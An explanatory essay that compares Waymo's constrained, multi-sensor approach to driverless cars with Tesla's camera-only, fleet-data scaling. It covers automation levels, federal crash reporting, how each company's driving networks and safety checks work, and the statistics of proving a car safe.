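# Waymo, Tesla and the Self-Driving Industry as a Test of Scale Against Engineered Constraint

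## The two strategies and the terms needed to compare them

A self-driving car, in the strict sense, carries people with no human driver. Two well-funded American companies have tried to build one in different ways. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis only in places and conditions for which it has engineered and checked its system, and it expands the area step by step. Tesla, the electric-car maker led by Elon Musk, trains large neural networks on data from its customers' cars and expects reliability to rise as the data and networks grow. Waymo's strategy can be called constrained deployment, and Tesla's fleet-data scaling.

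Waymo and Tesla are both trying to build a car that drives itself, so their rivalry can look like a test of whether engineering or scale produces reliability. Waymo's cars staying safer would suggest that engineering does, while Tesla's catching up and spreading faster would suggest that scale does. Such a test would also interest people outside the taxi business, because much of the recent progress in general AI, including the language models behind chatbots, has come from larger models, more data and more computing power. Researchers disagree about whether the same growth will also make these systems dependable. The alternative is engineered assurance, which consists of designed safeguards, tests and documented arguments meant to show that a system is safe before its makers release it.

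The companies themselves argue in these terms. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that more data and smarter models are not enough to put driverless cars safely on the road at scale. He said that even the best models still hallucinate, and a car in traffic cannot start over when that happens. Axios pointed out that Waymo stands to benefit from this position, because its head start of more than fifteen years makes it easiest for Waymo to meet the safety standards it recommends. The article did not settle whether Waymo is right.

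### Two bets

Google began its self-driving project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised that race and an earlier one in 2004. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller traces Waymo's design to the two races. No entrant finished the 142-mile course in 2004, and the best covered 7.4 miles. Five vehicles finished in 2005. Miller credits sensor fusion, which merges readings from several kinds of sensor into one model of the surroundings. Radar could still detect metal obstacles when dust blocked the cameras and the lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses). Google's team used the same mix of sensors and added detailed maps. Google spun the project out as Waymo in 2016.

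Waymo calls its approach "demonstrably safe AI" in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains what this involves. The company holds that cameras need lidar and radar alongside them. Its cars also use HD maps, which are detailed records of lanes, signs and road geometry made in advance, as an additional input. Because Waymo will not rely on a single network whose decisions nobody can inspect, a separate onboard system called the validation layer checks each path that the main system proposes and can block it.

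Tesla broke with nearly all of this. In 2016 it began fitting every car with cameras and a computer meant for eventual self-driving, and at an event in April 2019 Musk called lidar "a fool's errand". Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, argued that cameras and a good enough network should suffice, because people drive with eyes and a brain, and road builders design signs and signals for eyes. He described lidar as a crutch that makes progress look greater than it is. Musk added that a car that needs HD maps will fail when the road changes, and that making them for a car that doesn't need them is a waste of time. Waymo's reply, in effect, is that an input can be useful without being essential. Human driving shows that vision can suffice for some drivers, but it doesn't establish whether present cameras and networks are good enough. Miller notes that human eyes have capabilities that cameras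 lack.

The rest of Tesla's case was about quantity. By Miller's figures, in 2019 Tesla had collected over a billion miles of data from cars with its Autopilot assistance system, against roughly 10 million for Waymo. A Waymo car may have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000. Cheap hardware would put more cars on the road, those cars would collect more data, and the data would improve the networks, which would sell more cars. Musk predicted that over a million Teslas would have complete self-driving features by the middle of 2020. That had still not happened by late 2025, but Tesla has kept the same strategy. Paxton (2026), in *Cybercab Scale-up*, describes Tesla as betting that end-to-end learning will let it enter more cities than Waymo, and faster. End-to-end training uses the error in the final driving decision to adjust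 every part of the network, so engineers do not have to build and tune each part by hand.

### Who is driving

The engineering society SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and American regulators have adopted the scheme. Levels 2 and 4 matter most here.

In a Level 2 car, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person behind the wheel is the driver for the whole trip, however little they do. If the traffic lights at a junction have failed and a police officer is waving cars through, the driver has to notice whether the car is responding correctly and take over at once if it is not. Tesla sells its customers a system of this kind under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In a Level 4 car, the passenger can sit in the back and sleep while the system responds to the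 officer. If a dust storm becomes too thick for the system to drive through, it has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself, because no one in the car is expected to take over.

A Level 4 car cannot take a passenger anywhere she likes. It drives itself only within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, kinds of road, weather and other conditions it was designed for. The SAE definition, which ACT Research quotes, covers any driving automation, so a Level 2 system has such a domain too. Only a Level 5 system would drive everywhere, and no company has deployed one. Waymo expands its domain by adding whole cities; *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported the opening of Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. A domain's limits affect any statistic collected within it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger,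 2026), which compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers for 2021 to 2024, had to exclude freeways from the human figures because Waymo's driverless cars had not used freeways in those years.

A level describes how the makers intend to divide the driving between person and system, not how well the system drives. Under federal rules, a prototype counts as Level 4 if the finished version is meant to be Level 4, even with a safety operator on board. An excellent Level 2 system remains Level 2 as long as its owner must watch the road. The level alone therefore does not show whether a person was supervising on a given mile, which is the key fact for judging safety.

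A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a system would crash once every 50,000 miles without supervision, but its supervisors catch 19 of every 20 of these mistakes. With supervision, it crashes once every million miles. Now suppose a better system would crash only once every 500,000 miles without supervision, but its supervisors have grown bored and catch only half its mistakes. It also crashes once every million miles with supervision. Nobody could tell the two systems apart from their supervised crash rates, even though the first would crash ten times as often with the driver's seat empty. Counting the supervisors' interventions helps somewhat, but when a supervisor brakes early, nobody learns whether the car was about to brake.

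Waymo makes a related point when it calls improving a Level 2 system towards full autonomy a "false summit", because human supervisors may unconsciously smooth over the situations from which a driverless system would learn most. This argument favours Waymo, which already has driverless miles, but the arithmetic is the same whoever cites it. Tesla also counts its unsupervised miles separately. In July its AI chief claimed more than 380,000 of them without a "notable" incident, according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, and James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported that the total had passed a million by 3 September. Supervised miles may still be excellent training data, which is their main use in fleet-data scaling, but they are weak evidence of how safely a system drives without supervision.

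Waymo calls its driverless miles "rider-only", a term it was already using in *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). The name is slightly misleading because it covers every mile without a human driver, with or without a passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles are now empty. A car with no one in the driver's seat can also get human help remotely. Remote assistance can mean anything from advice about a blocked street to direct control of the car, and Teoh and colleagues note that the federal crash data do not distinguish between the two.

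### What companies have to report

Those crash data come from the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, first issued in June 2021. It requires named companies to report crashes in which driving automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For Level 2 systems, companies must report only crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involve a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Level 4 systems, they must also report crashes after which a vehicle needs towing and crashes that cause lesser property damage.

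Originally, companies had to report almost any contact involving a Level 4 car. Since 16 June 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has let them leave out crashes that involve none of the serious outcomes and cause $1,000 or less in damage, unless the company's car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. The agency mainly wanted to exclude cases where somebody bumps into a stationary robotaxi.

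The amendment brought the threshold closer to that of a police-reportable crash, one serious enough that a reasonable person would report it to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 Level 4 crashes reported under the old rules, from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged only 22% to be even possibly police-reportable. Statistics on human drivers come largely from police reports, so a raw count under the old rules makes a robotaxi look much worse than a person who drives equally well. Because the amendment raised the threshold, reports could also fall after June 2025 without any improvement in the cars.

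NHTSA designed the order to give early warning of defects, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) warns that the programme does not support "apples-to-apples" comparison of technologies. Companies do not have to report how far their cars drive, so the reports alone cannot be used to calculate crash rates. Private owners also drive most Level 2 cars, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the car transmits the data or the owner gets in touch. A company with good telemetry can therefore appear to have more crashes because it learns of more of them. In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order unchanged for now, while planning to turn it into a regulation. Publishing mileage remains voluntary. Waymo does so, but Teoh and colleagues found that other operators of Level 4 cars release very little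 mileage data or none.

### Is it an experiment?

In a natural experiment, circumstances give different treatments to different groups, much as a researcher would by drawing lots. The classic case is the London cholera epidemic of 1854. Two companies piped water to houses in the same streets of south London, but only one had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage. The physician John Snow found that cholera killed far more people in the houses with the dirtier supply. The comparison is convincing because the two sets of households were otherwise much alike. If the company with cleaner water had served only rich families on high ground, wealth would have been a confound, meaning a difference other than the one under study that could explain the result.

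Waymo and Tesla are harder to compare than the houses in Snow's study. Each company chose its own strategy to fit its business, and Tesla in particular needed equipment cheap enough to install in every car it sold. There are only two main companies to compare, while Snow had thousands of houses, and the two started years apart. They also drive in different places. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the vast majority of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which restrict such vehicles less than other states do, while Waymo does a great deal of its business in California.

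Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show which choice caused a difference in results, because "scale versus constraint" covers several choices. Suppose a Tesla fails to detect a pedestrian against a low sun, and a Waymo at the same crossing stops. Lidar may have made the difference, but a company could fit lidar to its cars and still train on fleet data at enormous scale. The HD map may instead have marked the crossing, or the validation layer may have rejected a bad path. Waymo's release policy might matter more than any of these, if the company had kept its cars off that road until they could handle it. The companies also differ in what they disclose, and so in what outsiders can know about them. Waymo's mileage is available by city and year, whereas in August 2026 Bonk could report only that Tesla's cars in Austin appeared to be running without supervisors (*Tesla's Robotaxi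 fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026).

Each company also uses parts of the other's strategy. Waymo has replaced many small models with a few large ones, and credits the same scaling laws that drove progress in language models (measured relationships between a model's error and its size, data or computing power). Tesla opened its taxi service in June 2025 inside a fixed area of Austin, with a safety monitor in each car. If either company wins outright, that will show that its combination of methods works. Showing how much any one method contributed requires comparisons in which little else changes, such as tests of one company's models at several sizes.

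As of early December 2026, Waymo carries more passengers without a driver than any other company in the United States. It operates in 14 cities and, by Hubbard's figures for September, provides about 357,000 rides a week in California alone. Tesla also carries passengers without a driver, some of them in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles in Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December but did not make clear whether that total includes supervised miles.

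## How Waymo's and Tesla's driving systems work

Waymo has described its driving system mainly in engineering posts, and Tesla mainly in talks. The two systems differ less than the companies' slogans suggest, but some of the differences are important. One example illustrates most of them. Suppose a crashed car blocks the lane ahead, the traffic light beyond it is red, and a police officer in the road is waving cars past the wreck through the oncoming lane. A driverless car has to find the officer, interpret her gesture, and follow it by driving in the oncoming lane and through the red light, which traffic rules ordinarily forbid, without hitting anyone.

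### A Waymo at the crash

Waymo's newest cars use its sixth-generation hardware, which has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and several external microphones (Waymo, 2024). The sensors' views overlap and reach up to 500 metres. At the crash, the cameras capture the colour of the light, the officer's uniform and the movement of her arm. Lidar measures her distance and the outline of the wreck, day or night. Radar tracks the speed of oncoming cars even through heavy rain, and the microphones can pick up a siren and its direction before the ambulance comes into view. According to Waymo (2026), the new cameras' 17-megapixel resolution let its engineers use fewer than half as many as before, and built-in cleaners keep them clear of rain and grime.

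Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that visibility was far better with all three main kinds of sensor than with any one removed, but he gave no figures. Lidar may add little when an officer in a bright vest stands ten metres away in daylight, but a great deal when she stands in shadow beside a flashing ambulance.

The HD map shows the lanes, the stop line and the direction of traffic, but not the wreck. Waymo's cars use the map only as an extra input. It helps most in poor visibility and at complicated junctions, and it leaves the onboard computer more capacity to process whatever is new. Musk said this kind of change would defeat a car that depended on HD maps, but in Understanding AI's *Elon Musk wants to dominate robotaxis* (2024), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the journalist Timothy Lee that its cars drive through altered construction zones hundreds, if not thousands,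 of times a day. Lee also doubted that mapping costs much. The San Francisco area has 43,000 lane-miles of road, and at $50 a mile, which he considered a cautious guess, a complete map would cost about $2 million.

Sensor data then enter a set of neural networks that Waymo calls its Foundation Model. One part, the fast sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It matches lidar measurements to the pixels that show the same spot, which gives each object a position in three dimensions. Dolgov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that speed matters when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car.

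The encoder passes on more than a list of objects. In early self-driving systems, programmers chose what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. If nobody had thought to include the angle of a pedestrian's forearm, the planning software never received it and treated the officer as a pedestrian standing in the road. A learned object vector avoids this problem. It describes one object with a row of numbers, and training, rather than a programmer, determines what those numbers represent. Training tends to keep information that helps the system choose good actions. For a pedestrian, some of the numbers may come to represent the position of the head, arms and legs. Lee infers from a 2024 Waymo research paper that the company's commercial cars use vectors of this kind. Waymo confirms that the encoder outputs learned representations but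 has said little about their content.

An accurate vector for the officer's arm isn't enough to establish what she wants. To interpret her gesture, Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. The company trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and then tuned it on driving data, so it can draw on knowledge of the world that driving logs lack. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lane past it may be clear, but the model can supply a signal in favour of turning round or taking another route. At the crash, the model is meant to relate the officer's gesture to the wreck and the waiting traffic. A diagram in Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, lists rationales and text among the model's outputs. Such models produce their answers piece by piece, which is too slow for steering, and they judge positions poorly. EMMA,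 an earlier Waymo research model built on Gemini, had both weaknesses. Waymo therefore treats the output of these models as hints.

Both parts feed the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, generates its own map data and proposes a path for the car. In this scene it would have to predict whether the oncoming drivers will hold back for the officer, then propose a path over the centre line. The full-sized networks, which Waymo calls teachers, are too large to run in a car. The car is instead driven by smaller student networks, which Waymo trains to reproduce the teachers' behaviour, a technique known as distillation.

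Before the car follows the proposed path, the validation layer checks it against physical limits, traffic law and the risk of collision. An officer's signal complicates this check because the correct path crosses into the oncoming lane and passes a red light. A layer that strictly enforced the traffic code would leave the car stuck behind the wreck, but one that waived the code whenever the main network reported an officer would repeat that network's mistakes. Waymo describes the layer as a separate AI system that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), so it can presumably weigh exceptions to some extent. Waymo's two posts on its AI don't explain how the layer resolves such conflicts or how often it blocks a path.

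It is also unclear how independent the layer is, because Waymo has not said whether it uses sensor data directly. Waymo says that the objects and road elements the Foundation Model outputs make it possible to check the driving on board. If the layer used only those outputs, a pedestrian whom the encoder did not detect would be missing from the check too.

Waymo built the Critic, another version of the Foundation Model, to find bad driving in logs from the road and from simulation. It is trained to grade driving for safety, legality and smoothness, so it can find mistakes that a crash report would never mention. For example, the car might wait forty seconds before following the officer, which is bad driving even if it endangers nobody. Waymo then generates better ways of handling the scene, adds them to the training data, retrains the driving network and tests it in closed-loop simulation,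 where other road users react to the car. The Critic grades the result again. Waymo puts a new version on the road only when it finds no unreasonable risk under its safety framework, which combines these measurements with expert judgement.

Waymo argues that without a good Critic the driving system would be "grading its own homework". The Critic reduces that danger but does not remove it, because the driver, the simulator and the Critic are all derived from the same Foundation Model. If that model misreads a gesture, the simulator may reproduce the gesture wrongly and the Critic may approve the wrong response. Waymo also feeds complaints from riders and the public into the loop, and these avoid the problem because they do not come from the model.

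### A Tesla at the same crash

A new Tesla has seven or eight cameras, depending on the model, and no lidar or radar. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, is the main public source on how the system processes the video. In a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) repeated Karpathy's case for using only cameras and added that engineers adopted other sensors during the DARPA races because AI was then too weak to extract enough from video. Thirumalai answers that AI cannot make sense of what the sensors fail to pick up. Both statements can be true, and the disagreement is about how often cameras miss something that matters.

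Tesla's network takes in 5-megapixel video along with sound, the car's speed and steering, and the navigation route. Elluswamy (2026), in the June talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, also listed maps among the inputs. In 2024 Understanding AI reported that a Tesla on a divided highway displayed the right number of lanes behind a high wall, where its cameras could not see. Tesla does use maps, though not HD maps, so the familiar contrast between a Waymo with maps and a Tesla without them is too simple. Tesla's latest software, version 15, also learns from the routes that other Teslas have taken at the start and end of trips, according to Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. Tesla plans to extend this to whole routes.

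The network turns these inputs into steering and acceleration commands 36 times a second. Tesla used to plan the car's movements with hand-written code, and Musk said in 2023 that a new control network would shrink more than 300,000 lines of it about a hundredfold. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) said Tesla made the change because what people want from a driver is very hard to write down. In his example of a large puddle, a car should normally avoid both deep water and the oncoming lane, but which rule it should break depends on how far ahead the road is visible and whether anything is coming. The officer's scene is harder still, because a programmer would need to set penalties for crossing the line, passing the red light and ignoring the officer, then adjust them all for speed and visibility. A network can learn these trade-offs from recordings of people who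 drove past similar scenes.

The network can also learn the wrong thing from these clips. By Elluswamy's rough estimate, thirty seconds of input amounts to about two billion tokens (the small units of data a network processes). From these the network must produce just two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration. So much data contains many accidental patterns. If nearly every officer in the training clips stood next to flashing lights, the network might learn to creep forward when it detects flashing lights and pay little attention to the officer's arm. To break that association, Tesla needs clips of officers without flashing lights, and clips with flashing lights where the officer is holding traffic back.

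The cars Tesla's customers drive could supply about 500 years of driving every day, far more than the company can store, and most of it is uneventful. Tesla therefore selects clips before collecting them. It uses explicit triggers and small networks that look for a particular kind of scene. It can also select clips in which the driving model's prediction didn't match what happened. Within days, a trigger for a person with a raised arm near stopped traffic could collect clips of officers directing traffic in hundreds of towns, including at night and in the rain. Waymo's much smaller fleet would take longer to encounter as many, which is one reason Waymo relies so heavily on simulation.

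Elluswamy's favourite evidence for the method is a clip in which the car ahead of a Tesla begins to spin on a highway. The Tesla brakes hard before the spinning car hits the barrier and bounces back towards the Tesla's lane. A camera-only network can evidently anticipate this kind of crash, but a selected clip doesn't show how often it does.

Tesla also uses closed-loop simulation. It trained a separate network to generate the next frames for all eight cameras from recent video and a driving action. Engineers connect this to the driving network, which responds to each new set of frames with another action. They can test new software on situations that an older version handled badly. In one of Elluswamy's examples, a Tesla had passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the newer network left more room. Engineers can also alter a recording, for instance by making another car cut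 in, and penalize the driving network for simulated collisions during further training.

If the Tesla stopped short and did not pass the officer, its engineers would want to know why. Besides driving commands, the same network can output vehicle positions, traffic light states, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and an explanation in words. Elluswamy's closest example is a road closed by cones, where the model reasons in text that it cannot go straight on and must change its route. If the car had driven into the cones, engineers could have checked whether the model had recognised the closure. Writing out this reasoning takes too long for ordinary driving. Elluswamy said in 2025 that the model could do it when needed, and in February that engineers could also add the reasoning during training and remove it on the road.

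These outputs help with diagnosis, but they do not control the car. Elluswamy called everything except the driving commands auxiliary. The network could correctly report that an officer is waving the car on and still not move it, because the report and the command are separate outputs that don't have to depend on the same internal calculation. Each Tesla also has two main chips, each running a copy of the network, and Elluswamy said in June that the copies cross-check each other. This protects well against a broken chip but less well against a badly trained network, since both copies will tend to make the same mistake about the officer's signal.

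Tesla has not published a technical paper on the network that drives its cars. Kurek's *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* is an abstract for a company talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Tesla has not disclosed the network's internal layout or the size of its training set. It has also not said whether a separate system can block a dangerous command in a driverless car, or what evidence it requires before it removes the human supervisor. Tesla says that version 15, which it began releasing in November 2026, improved the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25, but Nedelea notes that the company did not give the starting rate. *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15* (2026), from the Chinese news service 网通社, reports that Elluswamy said version 15 has about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), up from about 1 billion. It also reports that the robotaxis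 run the same software. Waymo is also selective about what it discloses and gives no parameter counts in its posts, but it has named the main parts of its system and explained what each one does.

### End-to-end training and undivided networks

Dragomir Anguelov, Waymo's head of AI foundations, says that "end-to-end" refers to how engineers train a system, and that a system with several modules can be trained this way too, although people often take the term to mean a single undivided network. Understanding AI quotes him from a 2025 interview, TWIML AI's *Waymo’s Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving with Drago Anguelov*.

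The mathematics is short. Suppose an encoder turns sensor data x into a vector z, and a decoder turns z into a driving path y. Let L be the error in that path, and let w be one parameter inside the encoder. The chain rule of calculus gives the effect of w on the error:

dL/dw = dL/dy × dy/dz × dz/dw

The middle factor belongs to the decoder and the last one to the encoder. The correction therefore passes backwards from one module to the other, as long as a small change in z produces a calculable change in y. If Waymo's system misjudges an officer's signal during training, the error is used to adjust both the decoder and the encoder, which may then learn to keep more detail about people's arms. In an older system, the encoder's output went into hand-written code with fixed branches, which such a correction could not pass back through. Engineers trained the encoder to label objects correctly,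 whether or not those labels were what the planner needed.

Waymo's system is end-to-end in this sense, and according to Understanding AI it already was in 2024. The company keeps separate parts because engineers can test them separately. For example, if they know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether the sensor fusion encoder found them all. Anguelov preferred a few large components to many small ones and said the field had not agreed on whether a single component would be better still.

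The distinction weakens part of Tesla's case. Elluswamy argues that modular systems lose information, such as how uncertain a measurement is, at the interface between perception and planning. This is a good objection to hand-designed interfaces, but a much weaker one to modules that exchange learned vectors and train together, because training can make the vectors carry that information.

### How alike the systems are, and what Waymo says is missing

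Lee wrote in Understanding AI in December 2025 that the differences between Waymo's and Tesla's systems are probably smaller than either side wants to admit. He pointed out that without its sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's system would closely resemble the networks at Tesla and at Wayve, a British company with an approach similar to Tesla's. He also suspected that Tesla and Wayve understate how modular their systems are because investors like the idea of a radical break with Waymo's methods.

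Tesla's later statements lend this suspicion some support. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) quotes release notes in which Tesla says it upgraded "every part" of its end-to-end network. The main change was to the vision encoder, which interprets camera images. Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos and also uses it in Optimus, its humanoid robot. Because Tesla can name the encoder and reuse it in a different machine, the encoder is a module in Anguelov's sense.

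Lee's comparison of the networks is convincing, although he had to guess at some details of both. It is less informative about safety. The encoder he imagines deleting gives Waymo's system its speed and geometric precision, and Waymo has chosen to keep it. Two companies could also run identical networks and still differ in whether anything checks the output and in how much evidence they require before removing the driver.

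In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons* defined a pure end-to-end system as one that turns raw pixels directly into steering commands, and warned that its failures would be hard to understand. It called the validation layer non-negotiable for expanding a Level 4 service safely. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Dolgov had already told Lee that a single network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

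If this means that nobody could ever validate such a system for driverless use, it goes beyond what Waymo has shown. The company has reported that its own attempts fell short, but it has not published the results or the standard they missed. Waymo's own network is also hard to interpret. Its modules exchange vectors whose numbers no engineer defined, so a list of detected objects does not fully explain why the car chose a path.

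Waymo's better argument is that a checker can work even if nobody understands the network. To check the network's proposed path past the officer, it only has to calculate where the car would be at each moment and whether a person or vehicle would be in the same place, which is easier than driving. This argument supports having a checker, but not any particular design for the network behind it. Tesla could add a checker to a single network, and may have done so without disclosing it. Its checker would still have to rely on the same cameras that feed the driving network, whereas Waymo can compare camera readings with lidar measurements.

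In June, Elluswamy called evaluation the most difficult part of self-driving, because a car can drive safely for a year and then have one incident that stops the whole programme. His solution is to keep a large set of difficult cases, replay and vary them in simulation, and use a network big enough to handle them all at once. Waymo uses similar tests, and also has the onboard check and a formal release decision.

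| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| **Differences that remain** | | |
| Sensors | 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars, microphones | 7 or 8 cameras, audio |
| Maps | HD map as an extra input | Less detailed maps, no HD map |
| Independent checking | Validation layer can block a path | Copies of one network cross-check each other; no separate checker disclosed |
| Evidence required before release | Safety framework must find no unreasonable risk | Replay and simulation tests; no published threshold |
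| **Differences that have mostly gone** | | |
| Learned models | Used from perception to planning | Used from perception to planning |
| Large networks | A few large modules trained together | One network of about 10 billion parameters |
| Use of scale | Driverless miles, simulation, large teacher models | Fleet clips, internet video, simulation |

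## What theory predicts about more data and about proof of safety

Waymo and Tesla now build much of their software in similar ways, but they still disagree about where reliability comes from and how much evidence a company needs before it removes the human driver. There is a theoretical argument for each position, and each argument leads to predictions that can later be checked against crash records and budgets.

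### The case for scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known statement of the case for scale, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton thinks researchers keep building in knowledge because it always helps at first, but the gains later level off, while general methods keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

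Driving could be the next example. A hand-made part limits a system to what its designer thought of, and more data can't restore a detail the designer left out, such as the angle of an officer's forearm. Alex Kendall, who runs Wayve, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that he founded the company in 2017 on the idea that one network would replace hand-engineered parts and HD maps. Wayve also argues, according to Understanding AI, that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. If so, a company could pay for training once and then expand cheaply.

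Waymo accepts much of this, saying that its large models let the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. Sutton's argument also applies less to the remaining differences. Lidar is another stream of data from which a network can learn, not built-in human knowledge. The validation layer does encode human knowledge, in the form of traffic law and physical limits, but its purpose is to contain the network's mistakes. Chess programs had little need for such protection because a blunder only lost them a game.

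Sutton was writing about computing power, not recorded data. Go programs could turn computing power into skill because they could play themselves endlessly at no risk. The nearest equivalent in driving is closed-loop simulation, in which Waymo reports tens of billions of miles. Someone persuaded by Sutton could therefore favor Waymo's simulator as readily as Tesla's fleet.

### What a fleet mile is worth

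Tesla's argument also depends on the claim that only a huge fleet meets enough rare events. Simple arithmetic supports this. In May 2026, Carscoops reported that Tesla's customers were adding about 29 million miles a day with Full Self-Driving engaged. Suppose that a mattress slides off a truck into a car's path once in every 100 million miles. Tesla's fleet would meet this about every three and a half days, or about a hundred times a year. Waymo would have met it about twice in its 200 million driverless miles. Two examples are very few to learn from, so Waymo would have to simulate more, and the simulated mattresses might not behave like real ones.

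Most of Tesla's miles, however, contain almost nothing new about safety. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, worked out what this does to training. A network learns by averaging, over many samples of driving, the change that each sample suggests to its parameters. Liu and Feng assume that ordinary samples suggest nothing useful about safety on average, but still add noise. Let ρ be the share of samples that are safety-critical. Then

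noise from training on everything ≥ (noise from training on critical samples) / ρ

where noise means the variance of the estimated change. This holds if ordinary samples vary as much as critical ones, which the two researchers consider realistic early in training. Their example value for ρ is one in a million. At that value, a company that trained on everything would need a million times as much driving to get an equally clear signal as one that could pick out the critical samples.

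If one mile in a million is critical, 10 billion miles contain 10,000 useful ones. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset for testing end-to-end systems, uses a looser standard. Its 4,021 clips, about 12 hours in all, show situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. Applied to miles, that cut-off would give Tesla up to 8,700 interesting miles a day. This is still a lot, and Tesla does filter its data, but the value of the fleet then depends on the filter. Liu and Feng explain why a good filter is hard to build. It has to find near misses as well as crashes, because training also requires examples of success, and even in a recording of a crash, the earlier part may be uninformative.

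Total mileage is therefore a poor measure of progress, though Musk has used it as one. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reported that he wrote in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles" of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". Tesla passed 10 billion miles in May, but its customers still had to supervise their cars. Musk had called that mileage necessary, not sufficient. But Waymo was already running driverless taxis with a small fraction of it, so driverless service in general can't require that much. A car that has only cameras or has to drive everywhere might still need it.

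Recordings of human driving have another weakness that collecting more of them does not fix. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that has drifted half a metre towards a row of parked vehicles. A network that imitates these drivers will occasionally drift, and because it has little training for that situation, it is then more likely to make another mistake.

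A simple model shows how quickly this can add up. Let ε be the chance of a slip at each step of a trip with T steps. If the car never recovers, a slip spoils every step that remains, and the expected number of bad steps is about

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

If a car has probability ε of slipping at each of a trip's T steps and has learned to recover within k steps, it averages about εkT bad steps per trip. At 36 commands a second, a ten-minute trip has about 21,600 steps. With one slip per million steps, a car that can't recover averages about 230 bad steps per trip, while one that recovers within a second averages fewer than one. More recordings of good driving lower ε but do little to teach recovery.

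Tesla has a good answer to this, because its cars now record more than human driving. When an owner takes over from Full Self-Driving, the car records the system's mistake and the person's correction. Waymo's test drivers also supply such examples, but far fewer. However, a takeover cuts the mistake short. Closed-loop simulation fills part of the gap by letting the system keep driving after a mistake. Replaying a recording cannot do this, because the other cars move as they originally did, whatever the tested car does.

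### How many miles would prove a car safe

Even if fleet data produced a perfectly safe car, its makers would still have to show that it was safe. Suppose a car has driven n miles without killing anyone, and let r be its true chance of a death per mile. If all the miles are alike and independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that is still credible, statisticians commonly ask which r would have produced so clean a record only 5% of the time:

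e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a self-driving car is no worse, n must be at least 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gets the same answer from the exact formula. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

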